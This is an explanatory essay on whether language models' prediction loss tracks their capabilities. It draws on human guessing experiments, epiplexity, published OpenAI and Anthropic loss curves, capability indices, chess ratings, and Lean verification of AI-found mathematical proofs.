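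A machine trained to predict human writing could become more capable than the people who wrote it, because people write down many things that they could not have predicted. A newspaper prints the result of an election that its columnists predicted wrongly, and a laboratory report gives a measurement that surprised the chemists who made it. A model that gave high probabilities to the tokens stating these results before seeing them would have to know something about elections or chemistry that the writers did not.

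Text can also be harder to predict than to write, because an author can start from the answer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery that names the criminal at the end. The novelist can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader has to solve the case to predict the name. Factoring is a stricter example. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a reader has to factor the product to predict the primes.

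This makes prediction an open-ended test in principle. How much of the score depends on such passages is another matter.

### Matching the text, mistakes included

The expected loss has two parts:

expected loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

The entropy is the loss that would remain if the model's probabilities exactly matched how often writers continue in each way. The divergence is the extra loss from any mismatch. It is never negative and is zero only when the match is perfect. Like the Brier score, the loss rewards honest probabilities, but these are probabilities of what somebody will write, whether or not it is true.

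Suppose that in a collection of quiz answers, 70 per cent of people name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 30 per cent name Sydney. A perfect predictor gives 0.7 to Canberra and 0.3 to Sydney, and its expected loss is 0.61. A model that gives 0.99 to Canberra and 0.01 to Sydney has a higher expected loss, 1.39, because it gives the correct answer more probability than that answer's share of the collection. Text sampled from the perfect predictor will name Sydney three times in ten, as the people did.

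The perfect predictor may still have learned both that Canberra is Australia's capital and that people often get this wrong. Further training or a different question might then bring out the correct answer every time. But a model that had only learned how often people give each answer would have the same loss. The Hutter Prize's organisers defend including errors in the text because errors carry information, since someone who types y for z may be using a different national keyboard. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand how people write, but less helpful to an examiner who wants to know whether a machine is right where people are wrong.

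Another difficulty is that nobody knows the entropy of a real body of text. If a model's loss is 0.60, the best possible loss might be 0.59, which would leave almost nothing to learn, or 0.30, which would leave much more. Mahoney shows why no procedure can settle this in general. A billion zeros encrypted with the password "foobar" look random to anyone without the password, although a very short program can produce the encrypted data. Apparent noise in a text may likewise be a pattern that nobody has found.

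The loss is also an average, and the tokens that matter most may be rare. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, 10 might give the answers to hard problems. If a model raises its probability for each of those 10 from 0.1 to 0.9, its loss falls by 2.20 on each of them, but its average loss over the whole sample falls by only 0.0022. A second model could gain as much by raising its probability for each of the other 9,990 tokens by about 0.2 per cent, for instance from 0.5 to 0.5011. The average loss would fall equally for both models, even though the first has learned to solve the problems and the second may only have become slightly better at punctuation. A tester could score the 10 answers separately, but someone would first have to identify them.

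### People against early language models

Even small and rather unimpressive language models predict text better than people do, which is a reason to doubt that prediction measures intelligence. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built an online game in which a player reads a passage from the web, guesses the next token, sees the right one and goes on to the next. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29 per cent right. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, got 56 per cent. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice did not help much, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, all scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

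A model's loss depends on the probability it gives the real next token, whether or not that token is its top guess. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so in a second game, Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one produced by a small version of GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They used the answers to estimate a human perplexity, which was worse than GPT-2's.

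These figures probably make people look worse than they are. The second game allowed only eleven levels of confidence, and some players found its scoring hard to understand. Tokens are unfamiliar units, and the gap in the first game shrank considerably when only whole-word tokens were counted. The players were individuals with little training in the task, drawn from the staff and advisers of an AI safety laboratory and the members of a Facebook group. However, in an earlier experiment by other researchers, the pooled guesses of 50 people on a podcast transcript were right 28 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for GPT-2.

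The models that beat people at predicting text were far from superhuman in general. People wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 and were better at answering questions and writing code. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh every plausible one, including details of style that no reader would care about. Predicting web pages also rewards remembering a huge number of names and facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that this wider knowledge may account for the models' lead, and adds that a model can predict well and still plan badly.

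Shannon's measure leads to a similar conclusion. The largest GPT-2 scored 0.98 bits per character on text8, a sample of Wikipedia reduced to Shannon's 27 characters, which is within the range he inferred from human guessing. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but nobody thought GPT-2 was as intelligent as a person. The Hutter Prize's organisers expected most people to agree that a program that beat humans on their file had reached general intelligence. The early language models make this hard to believe. Loss may still rank models, as it did in these games, but the point at which a model overtakes people has no special meaning.

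### Epiplexity

The loss measures what a model still fails to predict. Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of what the model has learned, called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Of all the programs that can run within a given limit on computing time, one minimizes the sum of its own length and the expected length of the data compressed with it. The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data. The expected length of the compressed data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part of the data that still looks random to anyone with the same limit on computing time.

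Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how the loss falls. The simplest estimate subtracts the finished model's loss from the loss on each new batch of training text, then adds up the differences. If a model trains on four batches of 1,000 tokens with losses of 5, 3, 2.2 and 2, and the finished model has a loss of 2, the differences add up to 4.2. Multiplying by the 1,000 tokens in each batch and converting to bits gives an epiplexity of about 6,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues recommend this method for rough comparisons and also describe a slower one with a firmer mathematical basis.

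They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. One rule produced patterns so regular that the model's loss dropped at once and then stayed flat. Another produced patterns that looked random, and the loss never fell. Both gave low epiplexity. A third rule, as short as the others, produced moving shapes that collided with one another, and the loss kept falling slowly as the model learned more about them.

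A predictor can learn more than its source contains because its computing time is limited. With unlimited computing power, it could simply run the rule, but with less it has to find shortcuts, such as learning what happens when two shapes meet, even though the rule does not mention shapes. In another experiment, a short program produced sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities, and the researchers showed the model only part of the table. The model learned to estimate the missing part from the sequence so far, which the program had never needed to do. This answers the objection that a model of human text can contain only what the writers put into it. Copied errors are still a problem, because a model may need abilities that the writers lacked in order to predict their mistakes.

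A model can even learn more from data on which its loss is higher. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which follows from them mechanically. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer the moves that led to it. The second format left a higher loss, but it also had higher epiplexity. After further training, the models trained on the second format did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

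Epiplexity measures how much a model has learned, regardless of whether it is useful. A model could learn a great deal of structure from its data that was irrelevant to a particular task, and Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee success at one. They directly measured models of up to 160 million parameters, far smaller than current ones, and extended the results to larger scales by calculation. In the chess experiment, they could tell which models had learned something useful only by testing them on puzzles and positions whose answers they already knew.

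## Records from AI developers: prediction scores set against ability

Epiplexity is still used in small experiments, but AI developers routinely record the ordinary loss of the large models they train. They rarely share these figures, although in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a series going back several years. Some of the models covered are far more capable than those that beat people at guessing the next token in 2022, so the figures give a better idea of how closely ability follows prediction.

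### A straight line among base models

The best evidence for a close link between prediction scores and ability is older and comes from weaker models. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well 31 openly available language models could compress three kinds of text: web pages, Python programs and mathematics papers. They chose recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen, gave every model the same amount of context, and counted bits per character because the models divided text into tokens differently. They compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, coding and mathematics.

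The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that every model fell exactly on a straight line. Scores typically differed from the line by about three percentage points, and rewording a benchmark's questions can shift a score by that much.

The correlation was this strong only when the text matched the ability being tested. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, it weakened to −0.62. In another test, models solved word problems by writing short programs. Their scores had a correlation of −0.73 with the compression of Python code and −0.79 with that of mathematics papers, but −0.93 with that of a mixture of the two.

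Three models from the Qwen family scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. They also showed signs of having been trained on the benchmark questions, so Huang and colleagues left them out of the fit. That was reasonable, but it means the fitted line describes models that were not trained for the test. Loss could also be used to check benchmark scores, since a score much higher than a model's loss predicts may be a sign that the model was trained on the questions.

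In 2025 other researchers repeated the comparison on code models, with more programming languages and tasks, and found a logarithmic curve. They suggested that the straight line was one end of this curve, seen over a narrow range. On a simple logarithmic curve, cutting bits per character by a given percentage always adds the same number of points. Going from 0.30 to 0.20 would therefore add about 1.4 times as many points as going from 0.40 to 0.30, so a straight line fitted to weak models would underestimate the scores of strong ones.

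In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made a related case for judging models by loss instead of size. They found that models with the same loss performed alike even if they differed in size and amount of training data.

All this concerns base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Huang and colleagues excluded other models because a model trained to answer questions no longer predicts arbitrary text well. But the chatbots and agents that people use have all had further training.

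### OpenAI's thirteen models

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of text. On this view, prompts and later training bring out abilities the base model already has, and surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. Pachocki therefore wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure of progress.

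OpenAI tested the 13 models on the same fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. Later models had losses below 0.8, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce new results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further large gains in ability between losses of 0.70 and 0.68.

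These steps look small when converted into probabilities. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 37 per cent. GPT-4's figure was 40 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 gives 47 per cent. Over that range, OpenAI's models went from holding a fluent conversation to solving problems that mathematicians had left open for years.

*OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据* (Yang, 2026) summarises several of Pachocki's reservations. Developers use different test texts, and loss does not correspond directly to any practical task. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers can greatly improve its answers without lowering its loss. Nobody knows the entropy of the text, which sets the lowest possible loss, and near that limit a small fall in loss might bring a large gain in ability.

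The loss levels at which new abilities appeared are also known only in hindsight. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. A model at 0.70 may well do something new, but the earlier figures give little idea of what. The model at 0.76 also differed from GPT-4 in more than its loss, because OpenAI had spent more than three years improving the later stages of training.

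### The bend in early 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted OpenAI's figures against the models' release dates. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit, so that model did not cause the change in slope.

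The speed is surprising because of scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and the data and computing power used to train it. When developers improve a model only by scaling it up, each further reduction in loss requires a larger increase in scale than the last. An accelerating fall in loss therefore suggests better methods or data, unusually fast growth in computing power, or something odd in the measurement.

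Part of the bend reflects which models OpenAI chose to release. GPT-4.5, a very large model from February 2025, had a loss of 0.876. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 in December 2025, and that GPT-5.5 reached roughly the level of GPT-4.5 the following April. OpenAI could therefore train a model with GPT-4.5's loss more than a year before its main series matched it, so only the part of the steep fall below that loss was new for the company.

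The steeper line also covers less than a year and is based on only a handful of models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the chart may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI says its sample of unseen code is small. Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help interpret the fall. The same models' loss on other kinds of text would be especially useful.

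### Fitting a capability index

Checking whether ability rose as suddenly as the loss fell requires a measure of ability that covers several years of models. A single benchmark is rarely enough, because the newest models answer nearly everything correctly on old tests, while the oldest models get nearly everything wrong on new ones. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale.

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model with whole benchmarks as the opponents, plus a slope a for each benchmark, which says how sharply scores on it rise with ability. A model of ability C facing a benchmark of difficulty D has an expected score of

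1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores.

Suppose every slope is 1. An old model scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark and 12 per cent on a medium one, so the medium benchmark is two units harder. A newer model scores 50 per cent on the medium benchmark, so it is two units above the old model. It scores 27 per cent on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark is one unit harder than the medium one. The newest model scores 50 per cent on the hard benchmark, which puts it one unit above the newer model and three above the old one, although the old and newest models never took the same test.

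As with Elo ratings, only the differences between scores matter, so whoever builds the index has to choose the scale. The research group Epoch AI set the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other models' scores have margins of error. Claude Fable 5, which led the index in June 2026, scored 162, with a 90 per cent interval from 159 to 166.

Since September 2024, the record score on this index has risen by about 14 points a year, up from 6 points a year before then. The change came with the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A straight line fits the record scores from then to June 2026 well. If ability had begun to improve faster in February, as OpenAI's loss did, later models should have scored above the line, but the strongest ones released in July scored about two points below it.

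This suggests that the bend in loss did not come with an equally sharp jump in ability. The evidence is inconclusive, because Epoch AI's data stop in August 2026, before OpenAI's GPT-6 models. An index fitted to existing benchmarks may also be slow to reflect a new kind of ability, such as solving open problems.

### Same loss, different ability

Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki 12 days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve scientific problems, write code and be helpful. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with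 Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four but third in ability. The other three have almost the same loss, yet o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate reported by Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

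In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. A base model may already be able to solve a problem in one attempt out of 20, and reinforcement learning can make it do so nearly every time. Developers measure the pretraining loss before this stage, so the recorded figure does not reflect the improvement.

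The loss also measures only immediate prediction. After reading the product of two primes, a base model has to give probabilities for the digits of the factors straight away. A reasoning model can first write out pages of trial divisions, but the loss in the table doesn't measure any improvement from this.

However, reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the gap between GPT-4o and o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months. The table can't separate the effects of these changes, but pretraining loss reflects none of them.

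Loss is still some guide to ability when models have had similar later training. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower and scores 10 points higher. Jiqizhixin's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线* (2026) reports that Anthropic's figures include an unreleased model from November 2026 with a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

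Over longer periods, differences in later training can hide this relation almost completely. OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost three years apart, and the two had similar losses, but Epoch AI scores them at 126 and 153. Someone who saw only the losses would conclude that OpenAI had made hardly any progress. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks the performance that users perceive. He says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge.

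### Ability gained at a fixed loss

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of recent progress bypasses the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic do not let outsiders run their base models, so Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and they range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text written after its training data ended, then fitted the equation

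capability index = constant + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The equation has an R² of 0.90, so loss and release date together account for 90 per cent of the variation in the models' scores. The estimate of c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two developers started from base models with equal losses but one released its finished model a year later, the later model would score 6.9 points higher on average.

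With the loss held fixed, open-weight models improved by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3. Ivanov compared the two rates and found that the first was 52 per cent of the second, with an interval from 35 to 75 per cent. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits to how low the loss may go until their safety methods catch up. If Ivanov's result carried over to the leading companies, such limits would at most halve the speed of progress.

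The ratio compares two speeds, so it does not mean that loss explains 48 per cent of a model's ability. The remaining 6.4 points a year are not a clean measure of what pretraining contributed either, because 13.3 is the pace of the record-setters, while 6.9 is an average over all 19 models, including some well behind the leaders. The release date is only a proxy for everything other than the loss that improved over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and perhaps training aimed at the benchmarks in the index.

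Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed companies, especially if they could no longer lower the loss and had to put all their effort into later training. They might find gains from later training more quickly than open-weight developers did, or run out of gains. Most small changes to Ivanov's method left the ratio about the same. Larger changes, such as using only one developer's models, could move it further, though 52 per cent stayed within their margins of error.

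### Different texts, different tokens

Anthropic and OpenAI each test their models on their own code, so their losses can't be placed on one scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A model with a loss of 0.80 at one company might be better or worse than a model with the same loss at the other, depending on how predictable each company's programmers are.

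Even within one company, changing the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can shift the figures. Suppose a model's total loss on a piece of code is 9,100 over 10,000 tokens, or 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 9,000 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the loss per token rises to 1.01, although the model predicts the code just as well. OpenAI adopted a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that its chart may not correct for this. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse next to GPT-4 than they should, so the flat stretch of the curve might hide some progress. However, the tokenizer changed in 2024, which cannot by itself explain a fall that began in 2026. Ivanov avoided the problem by using a measure of loss that does not depend on the tokenizer.

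Keeping the test text private prevents other developers from training on it. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement or look for copies of the text in OpenAI's training data, and code from a single company may contain many near-duplicates. The small size of the sample matters less if the text is varied. In one of the comparisons by Huang and colleagues, the correlation between loss and benchmark scores stopped improving at about 3 million characters, roughly the length of a few long novels.

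Ord had a different objection to the choice of text. Recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so they could have become much better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. Ivanov tested this on the open-weight models by measuring loss separately on web pages, code and a mixture of other text. The three measures correlated strongly, and the 52 per cent figure was nearly the same whichever one Ivanov used.

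Ivanov's results show that an open-weight model that predicts code well usually predicts other text well too, but they don't show that OpenAI's recent models follow the same pattern. OpenAI could have changed its training data more than the open-weight developers did, and Huang and colleagues found that the wrong kind of text considerably weakens the link between prediction scores and ability. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same 13 losses measured on web pages.

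Developers can make a model's score look better by training it on text that resembles the test. If they want to seem less advanced, for instance to stay within an agreed limit, they can raise the loss without making the model less useful. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z because it assigns zero probability to every token containing it. The model's loss becomes infinite as soon as such a token appears in the test, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

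A less obvious version would work too. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z and the model gives each of these tokens a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Each one adds about 115 to the total loss, which raises the average by 0.115. That would raise a model's loss from 0.80 to about GPT-4's level, and users would notice little except some odd spelling. An inspector with access to the probabilities would catch this trick immediately, but Ivanov suspects that less silly ones exist.

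Developers can also change the loss without intending to deceive anyone. oaoage reports that Anthropic considers this one of the measure's weaknesses, since how a company organises its training and formats the test can affect the loss. For instance, moving some material from pretraining to a later stage could raise the recorded loss while leaving the finished model much the same.

### Loss checked against human tests

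Anyone can calculate a loss without a human judge, but the case that it measures ability still depends on human judgement. A loss of 0.76 indicates what a model can do only because people have compared losses with other evidence. Huang and colleagues, Kaplan and Ivanov used a collection of benchmarks as that evidence, and people wrote most of these tests and decided which answers would count as correct.

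The models that Huang and colleagues tested were well below the level of the experts who could write and mark such questions, so errors in the answer keys could hardly have produced the correlation of −0.93. Assuming the same relation holds for models better than those experts is an extrapolation, and if the relation changed there, the benchmarks might not reveal it.

If a very strong model lost marks for correct answers because the answer keys were wrong, a regression like Ivanov's would suggest that loss had stopped tracking ability, when in fact the index had failed to measure it. The opposite error is harder to notice, because a model that had learned people's usual mistakes and repeated them in its answers could improve both its loss and its index score, and each would seem to confirm the other.

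The two measures can also agree because familiarity with the same material improves both. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which models did better on benchmarks whose vocabulary was more frequent in their training text. A developer who adds textbooks to the training data will probably lower the loss on textbook prose and raise scores on examination questions. That improvement is real but is poor evidence of how the model would handle a problem that no textbook covers.

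The choice of benchmarks can determine whether ability seems to have sped up. Epoch AI compared four measures of progress to see whether it accelerated when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, an index built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks with such tight restrictions. An index made mostly of tests like WeirdML would have shown a different trend for the same models, and loss would have had to match that trend instead.

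The size of a point on the index is also partly a matter of convention. The S-shaped formula determines how far apart two models are, and a different formula could stretch the top of the scale without changing any model's rank. So the claim that one model is better than another is more secure than the claim that ability rises by a fixed number of points for each fall in loss. The choice of formula affects Ivanov's ratio less, because the ratio compares two rates over much the same part of the scale. Epoch AI's list includes only models, so a score of 160 does not show whether a model is above the human level at anything.

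The mathematical results that Pachocki associates with a loss of 0.76 are a different kind of evidence, because no benchmark contained the answers in advance. But they come from one company, which had by then changed both the pretraining and the later training of its models. To show that the lower loss caused the results, OpenAI would need to apply the same later training to an older base model with a loss of 0.90 and test it on the same problems.

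## Results checked by games, proofs and events

The correctness of a proof, the winner of a chess game and the result of an election don't depend on a judge's opinion, so testers can use all three to assess a machine that is better than its examiners. People still have to judge some things in each case.

### Chess ratings above the human range

No person has reached a chess rating of 2,900, while the best chess programs have ratings above 3,500 on lists of programs. These ratings come mainly from games between programs, because a person who loses every game gives little information about the winner's strength.

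A chain of game results can connect human ratings to those of much stronger programs. Suppose the best human player has a rating of 2,800 and program A scores 76 per cent against that player. The Elo formula then puts A 200 points higher, at 3,000. If B scores 76 per cent against A, C does the same against B, and D against C, then D's rating is 3,600. No human has to play D to establish this rating. The formula predicts that D would score 99 per cent against the best human.

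Only the first link in the chain involves a person. If that link is wrong by 100 points, perhaps because there were few games or the player was not used to facing computers, all four programs' ratings are wrong by 100 points, but their order and the gaps between them stay the same. The claim that D is stronger than C is therefore more reliable than the claim that D is 800 points above the best human. The chain also assumes that skill against programs carries over to games against people, though no plausible correction would bring a person level with D. People still decide how much time and computing power each program gets, and a rating holds only under those conditions.

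In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim considers what would have happened if testers had relied on grandmasters' opinions instead. In 1970 the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was much weaker than a grandmaster, so grandmasters could have graded its moves. This would have worked for decades. But by the late 1990s the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless. A grandmaster who played against a program could not necessarily tell whether it was slightly or vastly better. Games between programs could reveal the difference, and Manheim says they showed that programs took about a decade after Deep Blue to pull far ahead of the best human players.

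### Fields without a winner

Manheim argues that this method fails where there is no competition to provide a superhuman standard. In medicine, for instance, testers compare a program's diagnoses with those of experts. If the program detects a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan, the test counts it as a false alarm, so the program's score falls because it outperformed the doctors. The patient may develop a visible tumour a year later, but somebody would have to go back and check to find that the program was right.

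Treatment is even harder to test. A program might prescribe a drug that would work better than the doctors' own choice, but if the doctors believed the drug was harmful, they would reject the advice and nobody would find out that it was good. Manheim also gives the example of self-driving cars. Accident counts can show that they are safer than human drivers, but not whether they would also be safer at much higher speeds, as long as they have to keep to the speed limit.

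A randomised trial could settle some of these cases. Half the patients would follow the program's advice and half their doctors', and researchers would count how many in each group recovered. They wouldn't need to understand the program's choices. But an ethics committee would have to approve the trial first, and it is unlikely to approve a treatment that every specialist considers dangerous, so Manheim's argument is strongest where the program disagrees most with people.

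Competition helps only if something other than a vote decides the winner, as the rules do in chess. Manheim expects mathematics to be another such case, because people can check a proof they could not have found.

### A proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function within a certain strip lie on the strip's centre line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months.

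Lean checks the proof instead, using a component called the kernel. A Lean proof has to spell out every inference, and the kernel accepts an inference only if fixed rules allow it, regardless of how plausible or interesting the argument is. A single invalid step makes it reject the proof, so an error in the middle is as easy to catch as one in the first line.

This guarantee depends on the kernel having no errors. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such checks, mentions that Lean has already had one soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false proof through. The people who verified Alpöge's proof therefore used several checkers, written independently in different programming languages. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set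 theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. All the checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run code, in case the original contained malicious code.

Someone could also get a dishonest proof past the checker by adding its conclusion as an axiom. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors. One of the independent checkers verified the whole proof in under half an hour.

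The communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, without having to understand it first. They said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas.

### Reading the statement

No checker can tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people have to read it. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. It is easy to leave out the condition that the numbers are positive when writing this in Lean. Lean accepts the resulting statement as properly formed, but the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

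Mistakenly allowing zero in a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem does little harm if a machine has to prove the theorem, because no proof of a false statement will pass. But if the test also accepts disproofs, the machine could "refute" the theorem by setting all three numbers to zero. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is worse. If someone wrote that n must be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and a very short proof would pass.

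This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit Alpöge's proof. Number theorists had vetted the statement, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

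Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. Xena says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, since a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false. But people would normally check the statement before trusting a proof of it.

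### 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. About 45 per cent came with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena found about 38 where the code did not state the manuscript's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved more than that, but a reader who heard that the manuscript had Lean code might easily assume that a computer had checked the main theorem.

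The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 14 other manuscripts that needed repairs, which they regard as normal in advanced mathematics.

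Three withdrawals out of 722 come to 0.4 per cent, but this counts only the errors people had found within a day. The real number could be higher, especially among the manuscripts without complete Lean proofs. One mistake can also affect several results. For example, the manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions depends on two other new results from the same batch. The original problem asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that none can, but the version for fractions was still open.

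### A famous success and a success rate

A proof of a hard problem shows that a system can solve a problem of that difficulty at least once. Suppose two companies each announce five solved problems, but one tried 10 and the other tried 5,000. The announcements look the same, although the success rates are 50 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who also complained that outsiders seldom know how many attempts a company made, what they cost, how much mathematicians helped or how much of the solution was already published.

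OpenAI disclosed in October that it had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made some progress on about 9 per cent. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of those 372, or about 6 per cent of all the problems. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, but the company released the prompts for only ten results.

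Even a published fraction of problems solved may not be a success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project that used AI to go through 700 conjectures listed as open on a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The project counted 13 as addressed, but for eight of these it had only located a solution already in the literature. The other five solutions were apparently new. Nobody had confirmed that all 700 conjectures were open.

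Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems in advance. Bloom, who runs the website, chose 68 of its most interesting and difficult open problems. Each model had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two and the other four models solved none. If the 68 were a random sample of such problems, two successes would fit a true success rate from about 0.4 to 10 per cent. One run also gives little basis for ranking Astra above a model that solved none.

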